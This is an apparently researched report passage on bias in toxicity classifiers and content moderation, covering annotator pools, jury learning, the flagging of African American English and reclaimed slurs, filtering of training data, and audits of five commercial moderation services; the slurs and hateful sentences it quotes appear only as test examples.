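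Chen and Lee also built four pools to resemble real populations: the US public, people who said they had done some moderation, people who said they hadn't, and Reddit's moderators, three quarters of whom are men. Women did better than men under the pool that resembled the public (17.5% against 14.9%) and worse under the Reddit pool (12.1% against 15.0%). Across the four pools, LGB users got between 9.3% and 11.4%, and non-LGB users between 14% and 18%. Black users got between 10.6% and 13.5%, the lowest of any racial group in every pool. Chen and Lee conclude that a representative pool narrows most gaps but leaves Black and LGB users under-protected.

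### Problems with the measure

The measure doesn't count the acceptable comments that are removed. The average rating in the survey is about 1, or "slightly toxic", so removing any comment that a group rates above that counts as protection, even if most of the group would have left it up. A pool that deleted everything anyone found mildly rude would score very well. Chen and Lee had the data to check for this, since raters said the comment should be allowed in 57% of judgements. For each group, they could have counted the removed comments that its members wanted to keep.

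Strictness can't be the whole explanation, because men vote for removal less often than women and still do best under mostly male pools. Another part of the explanation may be that few people rated each comment. A small group often has only one rater for a comment. If that rater is in the pool, she both decides whether the comment stays and supplies her group's only score for it. People tend to remove what they find toxic, so her group looks well protected. When someone else decides, the decision matches her score much less closely, because respondents' removal verdicts agree only weakly (0.14, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). The table, calculated from Chen and Lee's figures, shows how common single raters are.

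| Group | Comments rated by at least one member | Share of these rated by only one |
|---|---|---|
| White | 99.8% | 3% |
| Women | 97.0% | 15% |
| Men | 95.2% | 20% |
| LGB | 55.6% | 69% |
| Black | 47.9% | 76% |
| Asian | 26.5% | 88% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 93% |

Dividing the respondents into those born on even and odd dates would produce some of the same pattern. A pool of mostly even-born people would "protect" even-born users better, although birthdays have nothing to do with views on speech. Chen and Lee's narrow error bands don't address this problem, because they reflect only the 2,000 random draws and don't show how much the results would change with, for example, a different set of 462 Hispanic respondents.

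Chen and Lee's tests of other decision rules partly answer this question. Simulating a panel of five required verdicts from people who never saw the comment, so they trained a model to estimate how each respondent would have voted. With a single decider and estimated verdicts, the gap between women's and men's toxicity reduction still shifted by 12 percentage points as the pool went from 10% to 90% women. In the original simulation, Hispanic users' protection was 11 to 12 points lower under the Reddit pool and the pool of people with moderation experience than under the pool resembling the public. That difference shrank to 3 to 4 points with a single decider and estimated verdicts.

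The imputed verdicts may also have some of the same problem. The model's first estimates reproduced only about half of the observed differences between groups on the most toxic comments. Chen and Lee attributed this to a lack of information and adjusted the estimates to match the observed link between each group's toxicity ratings and its verdicts. But when a group has only one rater per comment, that link is mostly between a person's rating and the same person's verdict. A cleaner test would compare each person's verdict with a group score that leaves out their own rating. About 12,000 comments have two or more Black raters, which should be enough to try this.

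The low figures for Black and LGB users could also result from their higher baseline ratings. Black respondents rated the same comments about 0.3 points more toxic than white respondents did, and the difference between LGB and other respondents was about as large. Suppose moderation lowers one group's average rating from 1.0 to 0.85, a reduction of 15%. If a second group rates every comment 0.3 points higher, removing the same comments would lower its average from 1.3 to 1.15, a reduction of only 11.5%.

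Chen and Lee's regressions also imply that, among people who rated a comment "very toxic", Black respondents were less likely than white respondents to want it removed, and LGB respondents were less likely than others. So some of the toxic comments counted as under-removed are ones these respondents would have left up. Their higher ratings may well reflect a worse experience of the same comments, but changing the pool of raters wouldn't necessarily improve that experience.

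Chen and Lee say that they are not modelling any platform's actual system, which would include written rules, several stages of review and appeals. A company could add that the respondents gave their own opinions, whereas its annotators apply a policy. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed criteria brought average agreement to 94%, which leaves much less room for an annotator's background to matter. This reply is good where a company does label its data that way, but weaker for Perspective, whose annotators had a loose definition, and for users' reports, since people who report a post may not be thinking of any policy.

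It is plausible that changing who decides changes what stays up when people hold different standards, and this finding hardly depends on the simulation's details. The specific thresholds are much less certain, so a company shouldn't use 40% or 70% as a staffing target.

### Background and belief

A pool's demographic makeup is only a rough guide to what its members think. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs, including a standard set on racist attitudes. Five of the posts, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference," were hostile to Black people.

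People who scored higher on racist beliefs found these five posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). People who believed that hate speech does harm found them more offensive (0.45). Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants rated them 3.59, a small difference equivalent to a correlation of about 0.1. Black and white participants didn't differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts.

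The study's design accounts for part of the link with beliefs. One of the posts claims that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", and the questions on racist attitudes cover the denial of racial inequality, so the two partly measure the same opinion. In a second study, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, the links were in the same direction, but some were not statistically significant.

Sap and colleagues also expected white participants to find posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, more offensive than Black participants did, but found no such difference. In the second study, conservatives rated these posts as more offensive and more racist. A company that hired more Black annotators to stop its classifier from flagging these dialects might therefore see less change than it hoped.

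In a small pilot, Sap and colleagues compared the annotators' ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated somewhat better with the racism ratings of annotators who held more racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of other annotators (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is only a reason to look further.

If beliefs matter more than background, a company could choose annotators by belief. Sap and colleagues note that some makers of hate speech datasets have done so by selecting people with liberal views. But the company would then have to ask its workers about their politics and decide which answers disqualify them. Sap and colleagues instead recommend recording annotators' attitudes and publishing them with the labels.

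Kumar and colleagues found the same difference between groups and individuals when they looked for the best Perspective score at which to hide comments. The best single threshold for everyone matched what people wanted to see only 37% of the time. Setting a separate threshold for each age group improved that figure by about a fifth, and grouping people by other traits helped less or not at all. Giving each person their own threshold raised the figure to 68%.

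That gain is impressive, but the starting point was very poor, given that a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Kumar and colleagues chose the thresholds by F1, which gives no credit for correctly leaving a comment visible, so the single threshold hid far too many comments. Each personal threshold is also based on only a few dozen ratings and may fit some of them by luck.

With personal filters, people wouldn't have to agree on what each of them sees. But the filters don't settle what other people may see, which many participants cared about. When participants didn't want to see a comment themselves, 70% of the time they also thought it shouldn't be online.

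### A perfect classifier that people still disagree with

When annotators disagree, no single verdict can match all of them, however good the classifier is. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calculates that a toxicity classifier's score falls from 0.95 to 0.73 when outvoted annotators are counted too.

The researchers first had to separate real differences of opinion from slips, because people sometimes answer the same question differently the second time. Jigsaw's public dataset contains about 100,000 labels from annotators who rated the same comment again, and the researchers used these to estimate how often a label does not reflect the annotator's settled view. If six out of ten annotators call a comment toxic, for example, their method treats 54% of the labels as settled "toxic" views, 28% as settled "not toxic" views and 18% as unreliable.

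The researchers built a classifier to a popular design, and it scored 0.973 against merged labels but 0.726 against settled individual views. An imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority's label scored only 0.734 against those individual views, so better training could hardly have helped.

The imaginary classifier also caught 49% of the settled "toxic" views. In about half the cases where someone firmly considered a comment toxic, the majority of that comment's annotators disagreed.

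The exact figures depend on how one estimates the slips. A second method, which doesn't need repeat labels, raised the imaginary classifier's score from 0.73 to 0.81. But the same calculation barely changes the results for uncontested tasks, such as working out which meaning of a word a sentence uses. On that task, a classifier that always matched the majority would still be 99.7% accurate.

### Choosing a jury

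The main technical response is jury learning, which replaces the majority's label with the predicted votes of chosen annotators. Gordon and colleagues trained a model on Kumar and colleagues' survey to predict how each annotator would rate comments that none of them has seen, much as a streaming service predicts which films a customer will like. The model bases each prediction on the text of the comment, the groups the annotator belongs to and the annotator's own ratings of other comments.

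The operator then chooses the makeup of a twelve-person jury, such as six women and six men, or a certain number of Black jurors. The program draws 100 juries with that makeup, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. The median keeps a few unusual juries from swinging the result.

On the survey's scale of 0 to 4, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version that knew only which groups an annotator belonged to was off by 0.81. Group membership alone accounted for less than a third of the improvement, which fits what Sap and Kumar and their colleagues found. With the full model, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators, nearly closing the standard classifier's largest gap.

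When community moderators composed juries for the study, the verdicts that changed tended to be on more contested comments. Two annotators picked at random disagreed on 46% of those comments, compared with 37% of the others. An operator can also vary the jury by subject, such as by seating more women for comments about women, or look for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. An activist whose post was removed can't currently find out whose views the classifier learned from, and knowing what change would reverse the verdict would give her something specific to contest.

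She would still have no say in who sits on the jury, because the operator picks it. Most of the moderators in the study aimed for diversity or equal representation, and ten of the 16 whose juries the researchers analysed prioritised the groups that the sample comments targeted. Other operators might not do the same, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. They also warn that a platform could use its jury to avoid taking a position or accepting blame. They want operators to publish the jury's composition and let outsiders try other juries. They compare this with the right of parties in American courts to object when the other side excludes a juror on improper grounds.

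The method also risks treating a group as if it had one opinion. An operator who reserves a seat for "a Black woman" may assume that any Black woman would vote the same way. Gordon and colleagues guard against this by predicting individuals' votes, drawing many juries and showing the operator how much members of a group differ. But the final verdict is a single number, and an operator who looks only at that won't see the dissent.

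Real jurors also hear one another's arguments and sometimes change their minds, which simulated jurors don't do. The people whose ratings the predictions are based on rated a few dozen comments for a dollar, and they never see the posts that the program judges in their name. This is representation only in a loose sense, though it gives them more of a say than a majority label does.

The operator can choose only from groups that the dataset records. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, lists datasets that include details about their annotators. IndoToxic2024, an Indonesian dataset, records annotators' religion, disability and presidential vote, while CREHate covers residents of five English-speaking countries. A leak of such details could expose someone's sexual orientation or politics. Gordon and colleagues call balancing annotators' privacy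 with a transparent jury an open problem.

### The people who are hardest to predict

A jury of predicted votes depends on accurate predictions, but these tend to be worst for the people the method is meant to help. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict individual annotators' ratings on 46 datasets, several of them about toxicity or hate speech. Predictions were worse for people who disagreed more often with others who had rated the same text.

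The researchers had also expected worse predictions for people who had contributed few ratings, but found no significant evidence of this. A company may therefore be unable to solve the problem just by asking dissenters to label more. The model is more likely to mispredict the votes of people whom the majority regularly outvotes, and they have the most to gain from a seat on the jury.

Jury learning may do better than this suggests. Lowmanstone and colleagues didn't test it, and the methods they chose ignore demographic details, which jury learning uses. They also treated every kind of disagreement alike. Some annotators disagree with the rest because they click at random, and no model could predict their answers. Others disagree because the task is ambiguous, a possibility that *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) mentions, and then clearer instructions would help more than a jury.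 Asking annotators some of the same questions twice, as happened in Jigsaw's dataset, would help to separate careless annotators from those who consistently hold an unpopular view.

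## African American English, drag queens and reports of racism

Annotators judge how people write as well as what they say. The best-documented case is African American English, which many people use on social media to signal a cultural identity. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though speakers of the dialect hear no insult in the second sentence.

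### Dialect and the label "offensive"

To find out whether such errors begin with annotators, Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets often used to train hate speech classifiers. Crowd workers had sorted about 25,000 tweets in the first into "hate speech", "offensive" and neither, and about 100,000 in the second into "hateful", "abusive", "spam" and none of these. Twitter profiles don't usually state the user's race, so the researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The software they used had learned from 60 million tweets with known locations which words go with which census groups.

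The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more often annotators labeled it "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35). The correlations with the two hate labels were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14. A service that relies on such data is therefore less affected by this problem if it removes only hate speech than if it removes anything offensive.

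Almost all the correlations held when the researchers left out the tweets containing each swear word in turn, so no single word explains the pattern. The exception was the correlation for "hateful", which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets that contained a form of the n-word common in African American English.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets they had held back:

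| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection: share of non-offensive tweets flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First collection: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Second collection: share of non-abusive tweets flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second collection: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The first classifier was more accurate on African American English, even though it flagged almost half of the non-offensive tweets in that dialect. It got only 5.7% of the dialect's tweets wrong, so at most about 12% of them can have been non-offensive. A program that labeled all the dialect's tweets offensive would have been right nearly nine times out of ten. This imbalance probably arose partly because the people who compiled the dataset had searched Twitter for terms from an online database of hate speech vocabulary.

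The researchers also ran the classifiers on unlabelled tweets. The first classifier gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. The second put the probability of abuse at 24.6% and 11.4%, respectively. The gap was smaller when the researchers grouped tweets by the race users had reported in a survey, with African American users' tweets about 1.5 times as likely to be labelled offensive or abusive. A smaller gap is to be expected, since many African Americans use the dialect only some of the time or not at all.

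Comparisons like these show bias only if the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. Sap and colleagues assumed that it is, and acknowledged that checking would require a deep understanding of each community's norms. The false positive rates in the table don't depend on this assumption, because they count only tweets that the annotators had not given the label in question. This makes them better evidence that the classifiers made the annotators' bias worse.

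Other researchers got similar results. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2019 study in which Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found the same racial bias in all of them.

Dialect affected Perspective's scores less on ordinary tweets than the pair of sentences about "him" and "his ass" suggests. Its toxicity scores correlated with African American English at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections, but at only 0.06 in 100,000 random tweets. Most everyday tweets presumably contain nothing that would raise the score in either dialect. The error is most likely to affect people whose casual writing includes words that annotators took for abuse.

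### Telling annotators who is speaking

In an experiment on Mechanical Turk, Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators would judge the dialect differently if they knew what it was. They gave 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of workers. One group saw only the text. The second also saw the estimated dialect, and the third saw the author's likely race. Workers said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. For tweets in African American English, the share who answered "yes" was:

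| What workers saw | Offensive to them | Offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to say that a tweet could offend anyone, but only the author's likely race significantly changed how offensive they found it themselves.

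The instructions identified the speaker and also told workers that certain terms, such as the suffix "-ass", are harmless in African American English, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the dialect from that of being told how to judge it. A company that wants better labels may not care which one worked, since a paragraph of instructions costs almost nothing. But Sap and colleagues caution that some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and about three quarters of the workers were white. The lower figures therefore don't necessarily match the answers speakers of the dialect would have given.

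In their later survey of annotators' beliefs, Sap and colleagues found that people with more racist attitudes were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist. They suggest that some of these annotators think any sign that a speaker is Black brings race into the conversation, and count that as racism. They recommend recruiting annotators who speak the dialect or understand that its vocabulary isn't inherently toxic.

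Giving a live moderation system the same information would be harder. A platform would have to guess its users' race from their writing, sometimes wrongly and often against their wishes. A hostile outsider could also imitate the dialect to get more lenient treatment.

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, took the opposite approach and trained a classifier to ignore dialect. They used adversarial training, in which a second model predicts the dialect from the information the classifier uses, and the classifier learns to make that prediction fail. This substantially reduced false positives on African American English and hardly affected the detection of hate speech.

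Making a classifier ignore dialect should keep it from treating dialect as a sign of abuse. But it also removes information that a human reader would use, because the same word can be an insult in one dialect and a greeting in another.

### Drag queens and white nationalists

Reclaimed slurs, which members of an insulted group use among themselves without hostility, raise the same problem. Drag queens' humour often depends on trading insults, which linguists call "mock impoliteness" and LGBTQ people use to cope with hostility from outsiders. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) compared Perspective's toxicity scores for tweets by prominent American drag queens with those for tweets by other public figures, including white nationalists. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than the white nationalists'.

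Two invented tweets show how that can happen. A drag queen writes under a friend's new photograph, "Get off my screen, you hideous old bitch, I miss you." A white nationalist writes, "Every people needs a homeland, and it is time our guests returned to theirs." The first tweet is affectionate but worded like abuse, while the second calls for expelling people because of their origin without using a rude word.

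The comparison shows that Perspective's scores are a poor guide to which accounts are hostile to other people, so a platform that used them to decide whom to watch would watch some of the wrong people. But the comparison doesn't prove that Perspective failed by its own standard, since a stranger might well find the drag queen rude.

The comparison also doesn't show how many harmless tweets a platform would remove. That depends on the removal threshold and the scores of individual tweets, which an account's average score doesn't show. Suppose one account has 100 tweets that all score 0.4. A second has 90 tweets that score 0.1 and ten that score 0.9, for an average of 0.18. The first account's average is more than twice as high, but with a threshold of 0.8, a platform would remove none of its tweets and ten of the second account's.

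The choice of accounts matters too. White nationalists still on Twitter when the researchers collected the tweets had an incentive to write politely, because Twitter could suspend them if they didn't. Prominent drag queens are professional entertainers and may swear more than most LGBTQ people.

A fairer test would start from posts that should stay up. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) does this by measuring how much more often a moderation service flags acceptable text about an identity group than acceptable text about other things.

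HateCheck, a set of test sentences that Röttger and other researchers published in 2021, also uses examples whose correct labels are known in advance. It includes hateful and harmless uses of the same words, such as "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights." Sabadin and colleagues report that four models of the time correctly classified only 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, and that the two commercial services did worst.

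The same four models classified almost all harmless swearing correctly, such as "That's a great fucking idea". Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to the models having seen many harmless uses of swear words but few friendly uses of slurs. Dixon and colleagues gave a similar explanation for "I am a gay man".

### Reports of racism

Classifiers can also flag people who write in standard English and insult nobody. In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024) studied real posts from a social media platform for neighbourhoods. They tested five widely used moderation algorithms, including the newest large language models at the time, and all five disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being the target of racism.

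A post reporting racism has to mention race and often repeats what the attacker said, so it shares vocabulary with the abuse it describes. This probably explains part of the result. But these posts were also flagged disproportionately by human users, who could presumably tell a complaint about racism from a racist remark. Some may have thought the subject too divisive for a neighbourhood site, or resented what the post implied about their neighbours.

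When users' reports determine which posts moderators review, or supply labels for a classifier, the users' discomfort influences moderation, and better software wouldn't solve this part of the problem.

In a follow-up experiment, Lee and colleagues measured how such removals affect people who only see them. Black Americans who saw a community suppress an account of racism had a worse view of the community and of their own place in it, an effect Chen and Lee describe as a reduced sense of belonging. Jigsaw had built Perspective because abuse makes people feel unwelcome in a discussion, but in this experiment moderation had that effect. The experiment measured attitudes, so it doesn't show whether people would post less or leave.

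Lee and colleagues also rewrote the community's guidelines to present such posts differently, and found that the new version made people less likely to silence accounts of racism, whatever their politics. This is encouraging, because a platform can change a guideline far more easily than its users' opinions. The result also suggests that some of the flagging came from how people understood the rule. A platform could test the same change on an LLM that applies a written policy.

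### Filtered out of language models

Developers have used toxicity classifiers and lists of banned words to filter language models' training text. When these tools misclassify a dialect as abuse, less of that dialect remains in the text.

Google's C4, a large collection of web text, leaves out any page that contains a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that this filter had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and about 6% of those in white-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, although many of those pages were neither sexual nor offensive.

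Other methods act on an existing model. Developers may, for example, train it further on text that a classifier rates as non-toxic, or steer it away from toxic words as it writes. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested several such methods by comparing how well models handled different kinds of text before and after treatment. The models got worse in general, but the loss was greatest for African American English and for text that mentioned minority groups.

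Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the toxicity data used by the methods, in which African American English and mentions of minorities correlate with toxic labels. The detoxified models had learned to avoid the speech of some of the people detoxification was supposed to protect. Users who wrote to these models in the dialect would get less relevant or less fluent answers.

These experiments used models that are now very old, and developers have since changed how they train models to avoid harmful output, so the figures don't describe current chatbots. Developers can still make the same mistake if they choose training text with a classifier and don't check whose writing it discards. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective also labelled counterspeech (replies that oppose hateful speech) as hateful, so a developer who filtered with it would have removed some of those replies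 too.

### Whose posts come down

Tests of classifiers show what a platform might remove, but outsiders depend largely on users' reports to learn what it actually removes. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, surveyed social media users and found that political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported losing posts or accounts more often than others.

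Conservatives reported losing posts that platforms considered offensive, hateful or misinformation, including false claims about Covid. Transgender people often reported losing posts that followed the guidelines but that platforms classed as adult content, as well as posts about transgender issues and criticism of dominant groups such as men or white people. Black people often reported losing posts about racism or racial justice. Haimson and colleagues concluded that the removals of conservatives' posts often followed the platforms' rules, while the posts removed from transgender and Black people were often allowed or in a grey area.

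The survey can't show how often a classifier rather than a person made the decision. It also relies on users' descriptions of posts that no longer exist, and few people describe their own post as hateful. A conservative might add that calling a post misinformation takes the platform's side in the wider dispute over political bias. Still, the survey shows why counting removals isn't enough. Two groups can lose posts equally often, one because the platform misapplied its rules and the other because it applied a rule the group rejects.

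Users know even less when a platform leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people. The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* (2024) describes a study of marginalised users who believe this has happened to them. Instagram, X, TikTok and Facebook have distanced themselves from the practice or denied using it. Users usually can't prove that a post was hidden, and an innocent platform can't easily disprove it, because a post can also do badly when few people like it.

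### Posts that do break the rule

Platforms can rightly reply to some of this evidence that the flagged posts do break the written rule, so a difference in removals doesn't by itself show that the classifier made mistakes. Suppose a newspaper bans swearing in its comments. If 20% of one group's comments contain swearing and 10% of another's do, a perfect classifier will remove twice as large a share of the first group's comments. Similarly, a drag queen's affectionate insult breaks a rule against insults, and a report of racism that names a neighbour breaks a rule against accusing people by name.

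Platforms also rarely know who is writing. If a slur is acceptable from members of the group it targets, a moderator has to decide whether the writer belongs to that group, and people can lie about that. A flat ban on the word is easier to understand and enforce, and small sites with a few volunteer moderators may have no realistic alternative.

This reply is strongest for rules about rudeness and weakest for rules about hate. Under a rule against attacking people for a protected characteristic, removing a friendly greeting in African American English or a Black user's account of being abused is an error. Under a rule against swearing, the removal may be correct, and the objection is to the rule itself. A ban on a word isn't neutral merely because it applies to everyone, since it falls heavily on people who use the word with their friends every day and doesn't burden people who never use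 it.

A company could find out how many of its removals fall into each category by having people who know the dialect or community compare a sample of flagged posts with the written rule. It could then publish the share of wrongful flags for each group. The research on African American English doesn't establish these numbers for any platform, because "offensive" was a label in a research dataset, not a Twitter rule.

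### What newer models get right

A platform can't fix the problem just by making its classifier less sensitive. Sabadin and colleagues warn that this would also reduce protection for the dialect's speakers. Black users were already the least protected racial group in Chen and Lee's realistic pools. To spare more harmless posts without letting through more abuse, a model has to get better at distinguishing hateful from harmless uses of the same words.

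Sabadin and colleagues tested that ability in five freely available systems, ranging from a list of keywords to two current guard models. They used pairs of hateful and harmless sentences in eleven languages and measured how reliably each system scored the hateful ones higher. They compared the results with the accuracy of individual native speakers on the same sentences.

More capable systems did better in nine of the eleven languages, so there has been progress since the classifiers of 2019 and 2021. But in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than a native speaker. The comparison favoured the systems, because it didn't require them to choose a threshold. The test sentences are also short and come without an author or a conversation, which people use to recognise a reclaimed slur. The result doesn't measure performance on African American English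 in particular, or the performance of the strongest commercial models.

In their study of drag queens, Dias Oliva and colleagues had published ten harmless replies to hostility that Perspective wrongly flagged and ten politely worded hateful statements that it missed. The undated web page *Existing 'toxicity' metrics and content moderators* describes a retest of these 20 examples on the main toxicity models, which found some improvement. A model given a prompt based on a scholarly definition of hate speech, with no examples, classified between 70% and 80% correctly.

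That is 14 to 16 correct answers out of 20, when guessing would give about ten. With so few examples, a model that got 15 right could have a true accuracy from about 53% to 89%. The examples also exaggerate progress over Perspective, because the researchers chose them to illustrate its mistakes, and almost any other model would get some of them right.

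## Commercial moderation services compared

A newspaper that dislikes one supplier's moderation classifier can buy another's. The effect on what its readers are allowed to say depends on how much the products differ and whether those differences come from different views about speech or from mistakes.

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries between March and August 2024 to five services: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google Cloud's Natural Language API. The results describe the products as they were then. Perspective is now closing, and by 2025 OpenAI offered a newer model than the one audited.

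The test posts came from four datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit abuse. ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) concentrate on implicit hate speech, which uses stereotype, irony or code instead of slurs or threats. For example, one sentence in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset, ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin.

### What the error rates show

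The table gives each service's errors on a set of explicit abuse and a set of implicit hate speech.

| Service | Civil Comments: acceptable posts flagged | Civil Comments: violating posts missed | SBIC: acceptable posts flagged | SBIC: violating posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google cloud | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
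| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

On ToxiGen, Perspective made the opposite kind of error to Google's cloud service. It flagged only 1.2% of the acceptable sentences but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

Some of these gaps look like differences in values. If 100 of a site's 1,000 comments broke the rules, then at the Civil Comments rates Amazon would wrongly flag about 68 comments and miss eight violations, while Perspective would wrongly flag 30 and miss 21. Amazon is better than Perspective only for an editor who thinks a missed violation is at least three times as bad as a wrongful removal, and reasonable editors could disagree about that.

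Google's service would wrongly flag 526 comments and miss two. An editor would prefer it to Amazon's only if they considered a missed violation more than 70 times as bad as a wrongful removal. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Google may have deliberately made its service cautious, for customers whose moderators check every flag. But they worry that moderators who trust the software too much will approve its mistakes.

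Customers can also change the threshold, and part of the difference between the services is only a difference in thresholds. On ToxiGen, Perspective was slightly better than Amazon at ranking hateful sentences above acceptable ones (82.9% against 79.2%, where 50% is guessing), yet it missed far more hateful sentences. A lower threshold would have caught many of them. Google scored only 65% on the same measure, so no threshold would have made it accurate.

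Google's worst results may be partly due to how the researchers set up the test. Its service scores texts for insults and toxicity, but also for subjects such as "Health", "Religion & belief" and "Finance". Hartmann and colleagues list these subjects among the categories in their configuration, and used the highest score from the categories they judged relevant. If the subject scores counted, a neutral sentence about Judaism would look like a violation because it is about religion.

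Several of the audit's findings fit this explanation. On ToxiGen, Google's false positive rate reached 99% for some groups, and the worst results were for sentences about Jewish people and people with disabilities. The words that contributed most to its false positives included "tax", "weapon", "hindu" and "mormon". Hartmann and colleagues report that the rate stayed high in several configurations, so this may not be the whole explanation. Still, a newspaper that used only the "Toxic" and "Insult" scores might get much better results than the audit suggests.

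For Civil Comments and ToxiGen, the researchers kept only texts that all annotators had labelled the same way, so disagreement among annotators doesn't explain the gaps between suppliers on those sets. The gaps may come from mistakes or from definitions that differ from the dataset's, and a buyer can't easily tell which. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI didn't explain how they turned the idea of hate speech into something a program can measure.

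Buyers also got little help in using the scores. OpenAI advised splitting long texts into pieces of under 2,000 characters, but didn't explain what to do when one piece violates the policy and the next doesn't. Google told customers, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy." Suppliers have some reason to withhold details about a classifier, since these can help people evade it and may be trade secrets. But those concerns justify hiding a model's inner workings more than its definition of hate.

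### The faults they share

Comparing error rates across groups can mislead, because a dataset's posts about one group may be harder to classify than its posts about another. Hartmann and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they changed only the identity word. They compared the scores for sentences such as "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great", using about 26,000 pairs built from templates and 9,000 from real posts in HateXplain.

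Words for LGBTQ people raised the score in every service and both sets of sentences, and "gay" raised it most. Amazon's service had the strongest bias overall, against words for Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI's had the weakest. Words for Latino people mostly got lower scores than words for white people, which could mean that the classifiers are less likely to recognise abuse against Latino people. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few hateful examples about Latino and Asian people.

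Google's service showed no strong bias against Muslims in this test, although it had wrongly flagged a great many posts about them. The researchers found these results hard to reconcile, but both would make sense if "Muslim" and "Christian" each raised the religion score, because swapping the words would then change nothing.

In the third test, the researchers looked for the words that led to each mistake. They hid different combinations of words, resubmitted the text and calculated how much each word had contributed to the score. This took more than a million queries, even though they examined only misclassified posts from two datasets. Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" pushed acceptable posts over the threshold, while words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" helped hateful posts pass.

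Two of the researchers then read 928 of the false positives and 1,086 of the false negatives and sorted them by cause. Neutral sentences that scored high only because they contained an identity word made up 27% of the causes recorded for Microsoft's false positives, 20% for Amazon's, 18% for Google's and 15% for OpenAI's, but only 6% for Perspective's. Jigsaw had worked on this problem since 2017, so its repairs may have helped. Harmless uses of slurs and swear words were a more common cause for Perspective, at 23%.

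From their reading, the researchers also thought that some false positives were hate speech that the dataset had mislabelled. This made up 13% of the causes recorded for Perspective's false positives and 10% for OpenAI's. They were unsure about another 11% for Perspective and 13% for OpenAI. This uncertainty affects all the error rates in the audit, but it is far too small to explain the gap between Amazon and Google.

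A gay writer who leaves one site because its classifier counts the word "gay" against a post may therefore meet the same fault at the next, even if the second site uses a different supplier. The probable cause is a shortage of harmless uses of the word in the training data, which is what Dixon and colleagues found in Perspective's early data. Hartmann and colleagues were surprised to find the fault in paid products in 2024.

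### The same insult aimed at different groups

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared Perspective with newer systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, and four general-purpose LLMs (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). They wrote templates such as "All [group] are [insult]", some with a call to harm the group, and filled them with the names of 125 groups. Each group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences, so any difference between groups in a system's scores must come from the group's name.

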